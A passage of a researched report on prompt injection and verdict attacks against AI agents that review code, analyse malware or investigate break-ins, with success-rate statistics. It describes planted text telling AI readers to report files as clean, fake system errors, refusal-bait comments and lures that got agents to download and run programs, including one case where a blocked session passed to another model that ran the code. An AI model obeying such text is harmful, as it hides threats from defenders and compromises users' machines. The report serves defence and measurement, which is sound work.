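An agent can also read all of the right file and still misjudge it. Source files contain comments, which are notes for programmers that have no effect when the code runs. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had a language model write misleading comments for vulnerable code and adapt them to the detector under attack. The comments made four AI-based detectors miss flaws they would otherwise have caught, with success rates above 90 per cent on each. Simple, unadapted comments were far less effective.

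By contrast, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton, on a 100-sample benchmark, in which hostile comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also describes current models as resilient to hostile comments in code. *ALIBI* may have had different results because its detectors used weaker models or because its comments were adapted. Until someone tests the adapted comments on the models that resisted the other comments, relying on that resistance seems unwise.

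Material outside the code can also sway an AI reviewer's judgment. Programmers usually submit a change to a project with a description of what it does. According to *Trusting the Tool*, Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers by repeatedly refining such descriptions, although cruder wording could make the reviewer suspicious. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* reports that even ordinary context, not written to deceive, biased models' security verdicts.

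All these experiments concern vulnerabilities, flaws that someone could exploit later. A program that steals keys as soon as it starts should be harder to explain away with a comment, so the rates may not apply to openly hostile code. But there too, a verdict of "harmless" may rest partly on what the code's author says about it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had more success removing comments that the detector could not verify than telling it to distrust them.

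### What inspection still catches

Attackers try to mislead the inspecting agent because inspection defeats simpler attacks. Praetorian's target rejected several attempts before one succeeded. Imankulov's agent found a backdoor disguised as clumsy code. Milanov and Khlaaf mention an instruction that the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, planted to make coding agents delete his users' tests and code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but other agents did not.

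In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker's effort affects the success of an attack. They hid hostile code in real repositories and gave agents ordinary programming tasks in them. Against an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks produced in one attempt, without any study of the repository or the agent, succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time when the aim was to steal data and never when it was to destroy files. These low rates cannot be credited to inspection alone, because the researchers placed this code at random and the agent may often have had no reason to run it.

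When the researchers refined their attacks against the same agent, the success rate rose to 76.5 per cent for stealing data and 44.1 per cent for destroying files. Across four harnesses and four aims, refined attacks succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (72 per cent). They succeeded least often against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 65 per cent.

Anyone can buy access to the commercial agents in these tests, so an attacker can try code on them in private and release only a version that passes. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) describes the same imbalance in automated code review, where attackers can keep refining a submission but the reviewer has one chance to catch it. Passing inspection is therefore good evidence that code is safe, but much weaker evidence if the author first tested the code on a similar agent. The person who asked for the inspection usually can't tell whether the author did so.

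### Tying the program to its source

One way to detect a mismatch between source and program is to recompile the source and compare the result with the program supplied. Liao and colleagues built a scanner that compiles each Python source file with the matching version of Python, ignores differences that do not affect behaviour, such as file names, and checks whether the rest is identical to the supplied copy. The comparison takes about two milliseconds per package, and an attacker cannot influence it by rewording the documentation.

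They compared this with other checks on 100 altered packages and 100 packages with legitimate compiled copies.

| Check | Altered packages caught | Legitimate packages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any package with a compiled copy | 100 | 100 |
| Check that the copy's header is consistent | 0 | 14 |
| Analyse the compiled copy directly | 100 | 17 |
| Recompile the source and compare | 100 | 0, with 14 left undecided |

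The header check failed because whoever supplies the compiled copy also writes its header. Recompiling gave no verdict on 14 of the legitimate packages because they came without source code. The researchers' full scanner blocks such packages. This inconveniences honest publishers, but it is consistent with the argument at the start, because without the source nobody has read the code that will run.

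An agent can also skip the comparison. It can discard every compiled file that came with the artifact and use only what it builds from the source it has read, so the program matches that source. Liao and colleagues tried this as a repair, and it removed the hidden code from all 99 packages in the test.

Compiling a Python file does not execute it, but building a larger project often runs scripts that the project's author wrote. In the Arch User Repository attack, the build scripts brought in the malware. An agent that builds a stranger's project to check whether it is safe may therefore run the hostile code during the check. The agent should inspect the build scripts before anything else and build the project on a machine with nothing to steal.

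The build tools must be uncompromised too. Reproducible builds always produce exactly the same program from the same source, so independent parties can rebuild it and compare. But *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) explains that matching builds show the process is repeatable, and that both may contain the same implant if both used the same corrupted tool. A partial defense is to build a compiler with a second, independent compiler and check that the results agree. This exposes an implant present in only one of the compilers, but not one in a utility that runs after the compiler and is shared by every rebuild. Such an attack is unlikely to affect most people inspecting a suspicious repository, because the attacker controls the repository, not their tools.

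An agent that downloads code over the network needs to save a copy, inspect it and run that same copy. In 0DIN's demonstration, the attacker could replace the hostile code at any moment, so an agent that fetched it once to read and again to run could run code it had never inspected. The harness can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, to confirm that the file is still the one the agent read. If that file fetches more code when it runs, the agent needs to save and inspect the new code before running it too.

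These measures can ensure that the code the agent read is the code that will run, but not that the agent read all of it or judged it correctly. None of them will stop an attacker who hides malicious behavior in the source code itself.

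## Attacks that corrupt the analysis without running code

An attacker can try to keep the agent from reporting hostile code even when the code is not hidden. Such verdict attacks make the agent misjudge an artifact or stop analysing it, usually through text added for the model to read.

An attacker can plant text in a harmful file to make the agent call the file safe, for instance by ordering it to report that it found nothing. The text can also imitate an error message or a tool's output so that the agent treats its tools or session as unreliable. Or it can make the agent stop, perhaps by provoking a safety refusal. These effects overlap, since an agent that treats its session as broken may well stop. A false clean report looks like a completed analysis, whereas a refusal leaves a gap that a defender can notice if the surrounding software records it.

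### Malware with text for AI models

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded Windows malware that its author had named Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the malware that told any model reading the code to forget its earlier instructions and answer that it had detected no malware. When the researchers gave the sample to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the passage and continued the analysis.

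The malware's author apparently wanted the models to wrongly judge it clean, but it is unclear how serious the attempt was. The malware looked half finished. It set up resources it never used, and it printed the data it collected instead of sending it out. Check Point could only speculate about the motive, and one of its managers told the technology news site The Stack that the sample was definitely not at the level of state hackers. Check Point reports testing each model only once, which is enough to show that the wording was weak but gives little evidence of how better-written attempts would do.

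A year later, a much more capable program carried a more elaborate text. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes Mac malware that can steal browser data and stored passwords and give its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links the malware with high confidence to a cluster of North Korean activity. The malware contains 38 fabricated system messages, including reports that memory has run out, the disk is full or operations keep failing, and false warnings about security flaws. Their formatting imitates the way a harness separates its own messages from the file under analysis.

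SentinelLABS concludes that the messages are meant to make an agent doubt its session and then abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. But it does not report testing them on any model, so their effect is unknown.

On 23 June, a month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, the static scanners there still did not detect it, although Apple's built-in protection recognised that exact file. The fake messages probably did not cause the scanners to miss it, since static scanners mostly match patterns and don't interpret text as a conversation. But when scanners miss a file, an AI agent may be the only automated tool likely to detect it, which suggests why an attacker would target the model.

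The Slovak security company ESET found an attack it named GuardBreaker in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) explains that the attackers put a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment, where it has no effect on what the script does. They seem to have hoped that a model would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code, which downloads a program for installing further malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

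The intent is clearer here than with Skynet, because the script was part of a real attack and, in other recent attacks, the same group's malware checked whether common analysis tools were running. As with Skynet, evidence of an effect is missing. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reporting names no model or product that the comment has stopped. A model could decline to discuss weapons and still describe the rest of the script. However, safety filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its own break-in even though nobody was trying to trigger them, so a deliberate attempt might succeed.

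Attackers who publish malicious software packages have pursued several of these aims at once. ESET describes what two other security companies found in a broad 2026 campaign. Socket found fake system instructions and text likely to trigger a safety policy at the start of a malicious file, and StepSecurity found an instruction to report the package as clean. In a separate package, the attacker repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious script.

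A larger context window would not entirely solve that last problem. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, a study of AI code auditors, found that models struggle to isolate a few malicious lines in a large amount of harmless library code, even when all the code fits in the window.

### How common these samples are and how well they work

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed such malware for Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. He counted 84 distinct samples from four families between January 2025 and July 2026. The count covers confirmed cases and comes without a total, so the share of all malware can't be calculated. Still, 84 samples in 19 months seems low for a trick that may take one line of text.

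Skynet was the first case written up publicly, but Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, to be the first malware of this type. A comment at the top, addressed to AI models, states that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, though the script contains no code to generate them. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The copying shows that attackers expect AI models to read their files. It is weaker evidence that the comment works, because an attacker loses very little by adding it.

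In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. That rate would be useful to most malware authors, because they send out many copies, but it would be poor for an attack that had to work the first time.

Adding the text risks exposing the attack. Talos searches for such text to find new samples. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect it, because it must be in plain text for the model to read it. His argument shows that the text is available to a detector, but the detector may still fail to recognise it.

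### Experiments on reverse-engineering agents

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School tested both the attack and its detection on agents that do reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. These agents use a decompiler to translate machine instructions back into approximate source code, which the model then reads to describe the program.

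In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure built four small, harmless programs. Each contained text that posed as the decompiler's output for a different program and suggested that the genuine output was faulty. The researchers prepared the text using Qwen3-8B, a small model with freely available weights, then tried it on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Both models described the wrong program in all four cases. For example, one program created a file if the file did not already exist, but the agent reported that the program added two numbers.

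GPT-OSS-120B came close to detecting the deception. It used another tool to list the messages that each program could print, which included messages from the real program. In the simplest case, it left this out of its conclusion, and in another it attributed the unexpected code to reuse of older code. Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in the Friendly Fire attack, when it found that a program did not match its supposed source but ran it anyway.

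Crawford and colleagues tested only four toy programs, and they note that a human analyst would easily spot the long, pointless text inside them. They did not try the attack on commercial frontier models or real malware.

A second study, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Crawford and McClure, 2026), expanded the set to 20 programs. The attack succeeded on all 20 with Qwen3-8B and on 13 with GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen3-8B result is less informative because an automated search had adjusted the text until it worked on that model. The GPT-OSS-120B result better indicates how well an attack developed on one model works against another.

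The researchers then looked for ways to detect the text before the model saw it. A simple filter that searched for one fixed format missed all 20 programs after the researchers changed the format. The change also weakened the attack, which then succeeded on eight programs with Qwen3-8B, less than half as many as before, and on ten with GPT-OSS-120B. So the filter was of some use even though it caught nothing, because evading it made the attack less effective.

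They also trained a neural network to recognise planted text. It flagged all 20 programs when given a list of the readable text in each file, but only 15 of 24 functions (some programs had two) when given the decompiled code. A defender can't rely on the list alone, because text can be missing from it and still reach the agent through the decompiler. On a separate test set, the detector's precision was 0.833, so about one in six of the items it flagged was harmless.

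Finally, the researchers tuned the attack against the detector that read decompiled code. For 13 of the 20 programs, they found text that the detector passed and that still deceived the agent. The search used the detector's score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a company's private system normally couldn't see, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks. It still weakens Fetterman's argument, because the planted text was in the detector's input each time and the detector treated it as part of an ordinary program.

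### How the analyst's request changes the result

An agent investigating a break-in may also encounter planted text in the evidence. For *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Nakajima tested an agent that investigates a Windows computer through Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many machines. In his test, the attacker has already broken into the computer and plants text in records that the agent will collect, such as the list of scheduled tasks.

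He demonstrated three uses of this. First, the attacker could hide a malicious task by making the agent report that it had found no threat. Second, the attacker could divert the investigation by making the agent accuse a legitimate software updater. This is also a verdict attack, but it produces a false alarm instead of a missed threat. Third, the attacker could make the agent run commands on the computers it was investigating, which goes beyond corrupting the verdict and can lead to a compromise.

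Nakajima measured success only for hiding. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, running each combination 50 times, for 800 trials. The first request was formal and asked for a structured review with the answer in a fixed format. The other three were progressively more casual.

| Analyst's request | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
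|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured review | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The attack succeeded in 381 of the 800 trials, or 48 per cent, but the rate varied widely. With Qwen3-235B, it went from zero to 100 per cent when the analyst changed the request and the attack stayed the same. Informality alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the attack never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the analyst asked the most casual question.

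Nakajima concludes that a strict output format reduces the success rate to about zero across all the models. But in his results, the agent using GPT-OSS-120B still concealed the malicious task in six of 50 investigations (12 per cent). Zero successes in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

Other parts of the structured request, besides its format, may explain why the agent seemed to resist the attack. The request told the agent which signs of trouble to look for and included a sample answer with a verdict of "suspicious" and plausible reasons. A model that copied the sample would have seemed to resist the attack. Trials on a clean computer would have shown whether this happened, but the slides include none.

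All four models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Nakajima ran his demonstrations on Qwen3-235B, whose weights are freely available, because responders handle sensitive data and may need to work offline.

Restricting the agent's permissions in Velociraptor stopped it from running the attacker's commands but did not prevent hiding or diversion. Nakajima therefore also recommends that a person review the agent's answers, using a checklist to confirm that each answer follows the required format, contains no suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. A false report that nothing is wrong would pass all three checks. The reviewer would also have to look at some of the original evidence, which would use up part of the time the agent saved.

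### Why a refusal is not a clean result

If a scanner passes every file that the model doesn't call malicious, it will also pass a file when the model refuses to answer or the session crashes and leaves an empty reply. An attacker who can cause either outcome can get a malicious file through without persuading the model that it is safe.

This mistake also makes every other clean result less informative. Take the earlier example, in which nearly all safe files and one hostile file in fifty pass, so that a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by a factor of about 50. Suppose that attackers now add text to every hostile file and that it stops the analysis 35 per cent of the time. (Talos's figure for the best techniques covers any outcome that favours the attacker, so this is only an illustration.) If the software records each stopped analysis as clean, the chance that a hostile file is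 recorded as clean rises from 0.02 to

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.02) ≈ 0.36

and the factor drops to less than 3. If the software records stopped analyses separately, a clean result is worth at least as much as it was before the attackers added anything.

The software therefore needs a third outcome, "no verdict", for any analysis that does not reach a conclusion. As BugsToday recommends, when the model refuses to analyze a file, the software should escalate the file and never approve it. A refusal may also count slightly against the file, since harmless files seldom contain text designed to provoke one. But models also refuse legitimate security work, so a refusal alone is not enough evidence to call a file malicious.

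Software outside the model should decide when to record "no verdict". It can require a complete answer in a fixed form and reject anything else, which is a good reason to use Nakajima's format even if his trials overstate its benefit. It can also track how much of the file the model received, so that an analysis cut short by tens of thousands of repeated phrases does not count as complete. The harness can measure memory and disk space directly, so Gaslight's messages claiming that they have run out need not end the session.

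None of this detects a report that is complete but false. Detecting one requires checks that do not depend on the model. Planted text does not defeat pattern-matching rules, tools that extract hidden code or rules based on a program's behaviour, according to an analysis of one of the packages that contained it, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). These tools also have gaps. VirusTotal's static scanners failed to detect Gaslight for a month, so a clean result from such tools shouldn't override a model's finding.

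The planted text can be a warning sign. Developers have good reasons to address AI agents in a project's instruction file, but not to hide fake system failures inside a compiled program. Where the text is in a comment, as with GuardBreaker, the software can remove the comments and resubmit the code, keeping the original as evidence. This is harder with compiled programs, because their readable text often helps an analyst understand what they do. SentinelLABS advises anyone building these tools to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely, which would mean judging some files without the model.

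Attackers can also exploit escalation. ESET warns that they could cause delays by steering agents towards actions that require human review, and anyone can produce files that a model will refuse to read. Retrying these files with a different model would clear some of the backlog, provided that each file stays blocked until a model or a person reaches a verdict.

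## What reported success rates measure

In Nakajima's trials, the same attack on the same model succeeded in none of 50 investigations or in all 50, depending on how the analyst worded the request. Other conditions can change a success rate almost as much, and people often quote the rate without stating those conditions.

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached a stated goal. It describes only those trials, but people who quote it usually mean something broader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds under certain conditions. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and the trials measured them properly. It would be a mistake, for example, to prefer a new medical treatment because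 its two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year rate. The paper's examples come from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on agents.

Anyone who wants to use a published rate needs to know:

- which model acted, and with what settings
- which harness it ran in
- what the harness let it do without asking
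- what the user requested
- what counted as success
- how many designs the attacker tried and discarded first

### 314 instructions against Copilot and Cursor

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show how much several of these conditions matter. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on a public library of tests that imitate known attacker techniques. They planted each one in a rule file, which serves the same purpose as AGENTS.md, and tried it on two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The user asked the agent to tidy up the project's code following the rule file. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval. The planted text consisted of direct commands, so these attacks were not lures.

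Success rates ranged from 41.1 to 84.1 per cent across nine combinations of project, editor and model. The highest rate comes from a Cursor mode that chooses the model automatically, so the model behind it is unknown. On one project, the researchers ran the same two models in both editors.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

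Gemini was easier to attack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot. Each success rate comes from 314 tests, so chance probably doesn't explain either gap. A success rate measures a model and a harness together, and a ranking of models in one editor may not hold in another.

Liu and colleagues also took 20 of the instructions and varied the wording around them. Between 0 and 19 of the 20 succeeded, depending on the wording. A researcher who had tried only the least effective wording would have reported that Cursor resisted every attack. Changing the user's request mattered much less, and 15 to 19 of the 20 succeeded. That differs from Nakajima's result and from the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where the request helped determine whether Codex ran the poisoned file. Cursor's agent read the rule file whatever the user asked for.

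The criterion for success was loose, because a test counted if the agent's command matched at least a fifth of the expected one, or any single part of it that was not routine set-up. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 339 tests by hand and found that the automatic scoring was right 99.1 per cent of the time, but that the agent had carried out the whole intended action in only 89.6 per cent of the successes. If that share also holds for the tests with the highest success rate, 84 per cent, the agent carried out the whole action in about 75 per cent of them. Many of the instructions were only to collect information about the system, and these succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Instructions to send data out succeeded in 25 of 45 tests, or 55.6 per cent, which is the more relevant figure for a user worried about stolen keys.

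A success rate can mislead when it is quoted without its conditions. A later survey, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), cites this experiment and gives success rates of 84 per cent for stealing data and 41 per cent for keeping a foothold on the machine. But those figures are the highest and lowest rates across editors, models and projects. Stealing data had the lowest average success rate of the 11 attack types in the original experiment, yet the survey presents it as the most successful.

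The experiment dates from 2025, and both named models are several generations old, so its absolute success rates are poor evidence about current agents. The differences it found between editors and between wordings are more likely to still hold, though nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Hand-made lures in five or ten trials

The researcher who built the puzzle repositories publishes as veganmosfet and has made further versions for newer models. In the five trials tabulated below, the user asked for a summary of the repository, and the harness ran commands without requiring the user's approval. A trial counted as a success if the agent downloaded a program from the researcher's server and ran it. If the program had been harmful, each success would have compromised any machine with something worth protecting.

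In the June trial in *YOLO is Russian Roulette*, the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts with GPT-5.5. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported ten successes in ten. Those sessions started with Anthropic's Fable 5, but its safety classifiers, which are filters that block sensitive material, flagged the puzzle. Claude Code then handed the session to Opus 4.8, which ran the program. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet reported that Fable 5 itself ran the program in four of ten sessions. (RCE is remote code execution, or running code on someone else's machine.) Later in July, an update to that post reported five successes in five for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a new design.

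| Trial (2026) | Model that acted | Harness | Ran the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5, high effort | Codex | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| July | Opus 4.8, after a switch from Fable 5 | Claude Code | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| July | Fable 5 | Claude Code | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| July follow-up | Fable 5, extra-high effort | Claude Code | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| July follow-up | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | Codex | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |

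The last column shows how little a handful of trials can establish. It gives the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. With an observed rate *p* in *n* trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine of ten, the interval is (1.092 ± 0.267)/1.384, or about 60 to 98 per cent. For four of ten, it is (0.592 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 17 to 69 per cent. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the two rates are equal, so a direct test is better. If GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had been equally easy to fool, a gap at least this wide would have turned up about 6 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence of a difference.

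Even a clear difference in success rates would not rank the models, because the researcher changed the puzzle between trials. In the follow-up, each model had its own version of the file that introduces the repository. Successful attacks on Fable 5 rose from four in ten attempts to five in five within the month, although veganmosfet found models harder to fool at the extra-high effort setting. The new design is the most likely reason for the rise. Each result in the table therefore covers one model with one lure, and no lure appears with two models. The same limit applies to a trial outside the table. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports six successes in ten attempts with a different user request and an approval classifier switched on.

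The failed attacks also need interpreting, because they failed for different reasons. The one failure against GPT-5.5 was a session in which the model worked out what the scrambled program would do and did not run it. Fable 5 found the hidden code in two of the six failures against it. In the other four, the safety classifiers intervened, and the researcher ended the session after Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8. Counting these four as failures is fair if the rate measures whether Fable 5 ran the program. But a real user might have let the session continue, and nobody knows what Opus 4.8 would have done with that version of the puzzle. If only the six sessions that stayed with Fable 5 count, the attack's success rate is four in six, with an interval of 30 to 90 per cent.

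None of the write-ups says how many designs failed first. According to veganmosfet, designs that did not set off Fable 5's safety classifiers were hard to find, and the finished ones do not work with every conversation history. Discarded designs matter because picking the best of many attempts inflates a rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 designs five times each, and every design works exactly half the time. The chance that at least one of them scores five out of five is

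1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

The tester can remove this bias by choosing a design and then counting only new trials of it. The trials by veganmosfet used fresh sessions, but the write-ups do not state whether the design was final before counting began.

Attackers also choose their best design, so the success rate of a finished lure is the right kind of figure for someone who expects a determined attacker. It doesn't measure how much work the lure took or how many people could have built it.

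### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Success rates were much lower in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three kinds of scenario, those with coding agents had the lowest rate, at 2.51 per cent.

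Dziemian and colleagues' success rate differs from veganmosfet's results partly because of how they count attempts. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attempt for judging only if it seemed promising, which they did 67,634 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, including those never submitted. The success rate among submitted attempts is 12.8 per cent.

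The competition's test was also stricter, because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and keep it out of its final answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about 16 per cent of the time, but only about half of those cases met the other criteria. Fewer than a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions met them. By contrast, veganmosfet counted every run of the program as a success, whatever the agent told the user afterwards. For readers concerned only with whether hostile code runs, the competition's headline figures are probably too low.

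Other rules favoured the attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to bring about, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off protective filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The qualification matters for lures because each participant controlled one passage in one source and could not react to what the agent did next, which left little room for a trail of clues spread over several pages. The bound does not cover the kind of attack that veganmosfet tested.

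### From one try to many

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. At 0.5 per cent per try, 100 tries give

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So even at a success rate that looks negligible, a patient attacker would have about a 39 per cent chance of getting through. After 1,000 tries, success would be almost certain.

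Real attempts are seldom independent, however. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45 per cent of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have been expected to break about 24 scenarios at least once, but it broke only eight.

Figures for an older model show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when the model was using a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single try and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 tries. If every try had the same 17.8 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the success rate would have reached 78.6 per cent by about the eighth try.

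The shortfall arises because an average hides differences between targets. If attacks succeed on 10 per cent of tries against one target in 20 and never against the others, the average success rate is 0.5 per cent. But 100 tries at a randomly chosen target will produce at least one success only about 5 per cent of the time. The formula gave 39 per cent for the same average.

The formula can also give too low an estimate, because attackers learn from their failures, as Yang and colleagues did when they refined their attacks. The competition showed less of this learning. Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, apart from some jumps that may reflect the discovery of a reusable attack. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

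If 100 developers open a published repository with the same agent, those are not 100 independent attempts, because the agent faces the same attack design each time. The attack may succeed with most of the developers or fail with all of them, depending on how well its design suits the agent. Using the number of downloads as the number of attempts in the formula would be misleading in either case.

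A reported success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to about 0.13 per cent per attempt. The 2.0 per cent therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 0.5 per cent in the competition. The two tests also used different attacks.

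### How a low average and a high targeted rate can both be true

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safety classifiers around it. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 0.45 per cent of its attempts on that model, while veganmosfet's lures succeeded in four of ten and then five of five.

Both results can be correct. Suppose one design in 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work. An attacker who picks designs at random succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, and an attacker who has found the working one succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The average depends heavily on how hard it is to find a working design, while the targeted rate measures how well that design works once found.

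The competition's data contain both kinds of rate. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks. On Claude and GPT models, attacks that had already succeeded against a model succeeded again at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, that is at least 100 times its average rate. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, at rates between 44 and 81 per cent. Some reruns failed, which shows that one success does not make an attack reliable.

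Anthropic's attacker had less opportunity to specialise than veganmosfet did, because it developed its attacks on earlier models and Anthropic then used them on the new one. Against Sonnet 4.6, one of those earlier models, the attacker succeeded in 12.71 per cent of attempts with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Anthropic warns that this figure is not comparable with the others because the attacker had practised on Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is also a weaker model, so practice accounts for only part of the gap between its figure and the others. Against Opus 4.8, the attacker's success rate also varied with the setting, from 7.03 per cent with extended thinking to 17.44 per cent without it.

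The two tests may also have covered different kinds of attack. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent processes. The lures that worked for veganmosfet contained one mild instruction, to solve a puzzle, and relied mostly on the agent's tendency to finish it.

A company choosing between agents can use the average success rate to compare them if every agent faced the same attacks, because a lower rate means more work for the attacker. But the average greatly understates the risk to a responder about to open a file that someone may have prepared for the responder's agent. It includes thousands of poor attempts that a competent attacker would never have released.

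### Success outside the laboratory

No published figure shows what share of hostile artifacts compromise the agents that inspect them in ordinary use. Friendly Fire was a researchers' demonstration, as was 0DIN's repository, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). The planted AGENTS.md file was a real attack, but Forever Security blocked it and measured its success rate only in the laboratory.

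Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that the threat already exists. They list publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other tools. They also cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4 per cent of 3,984 agent skills from large public registries. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91 per cent combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

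This is good evidence that attackers are trying these attacks and that the tools have had exploitable flaws, but it doesn't show how often the attacks work. A malicious skill may sit in a registry without anyone installing it, and a vendor may fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

Calculating how often these attacks succeed in real use would require counting how often agents opened hostile artifacts and how often that led to a compromise. Both counts are hard to obtain. Users have no reason to report a failed attack when the agent ignores a planted instruction and finishes its task. Successful attacks also go unreported if the agent's final answer leaves out what happened, as most of the competition's scenarios required. Even when investigators know that a machine has been attacked, they may struggle to separate the agent's actions from the intruder's, as Huntress did. A success rate cannot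 be calculated from public incidents because unknown proportions of both failed and successful attacks go unreported.

Agent developers are in a better position because some run filters that look for planted instructions in live sessions. They could publish how many sessions contained such instructions and in what share of those the agent acted on them. These figures would still omit planted instructions that the filters don't recognise.

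To estimate their risk, users also need to know how often their agents open hostile files. If an attack works half the time, a developer whose agent opens two hostile repositories a year will be compromised about once a year on average. If it works 0.5 per cent of the time, the agent would have to open 200 hostile files a year for the developer to be compromised as often. That many would be very unusual for most developers, but not for a malware laboratory.

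## Whether suspicion protects an agent

Developers can rarely tell in advance which repositories are hostile, so it would help if their agents could. A suspicious agent treats the description that comes with an artifact as a claim to be checked. If a README describes a bundled program as a security checker, for example, the agent looks for evidence that it is one.

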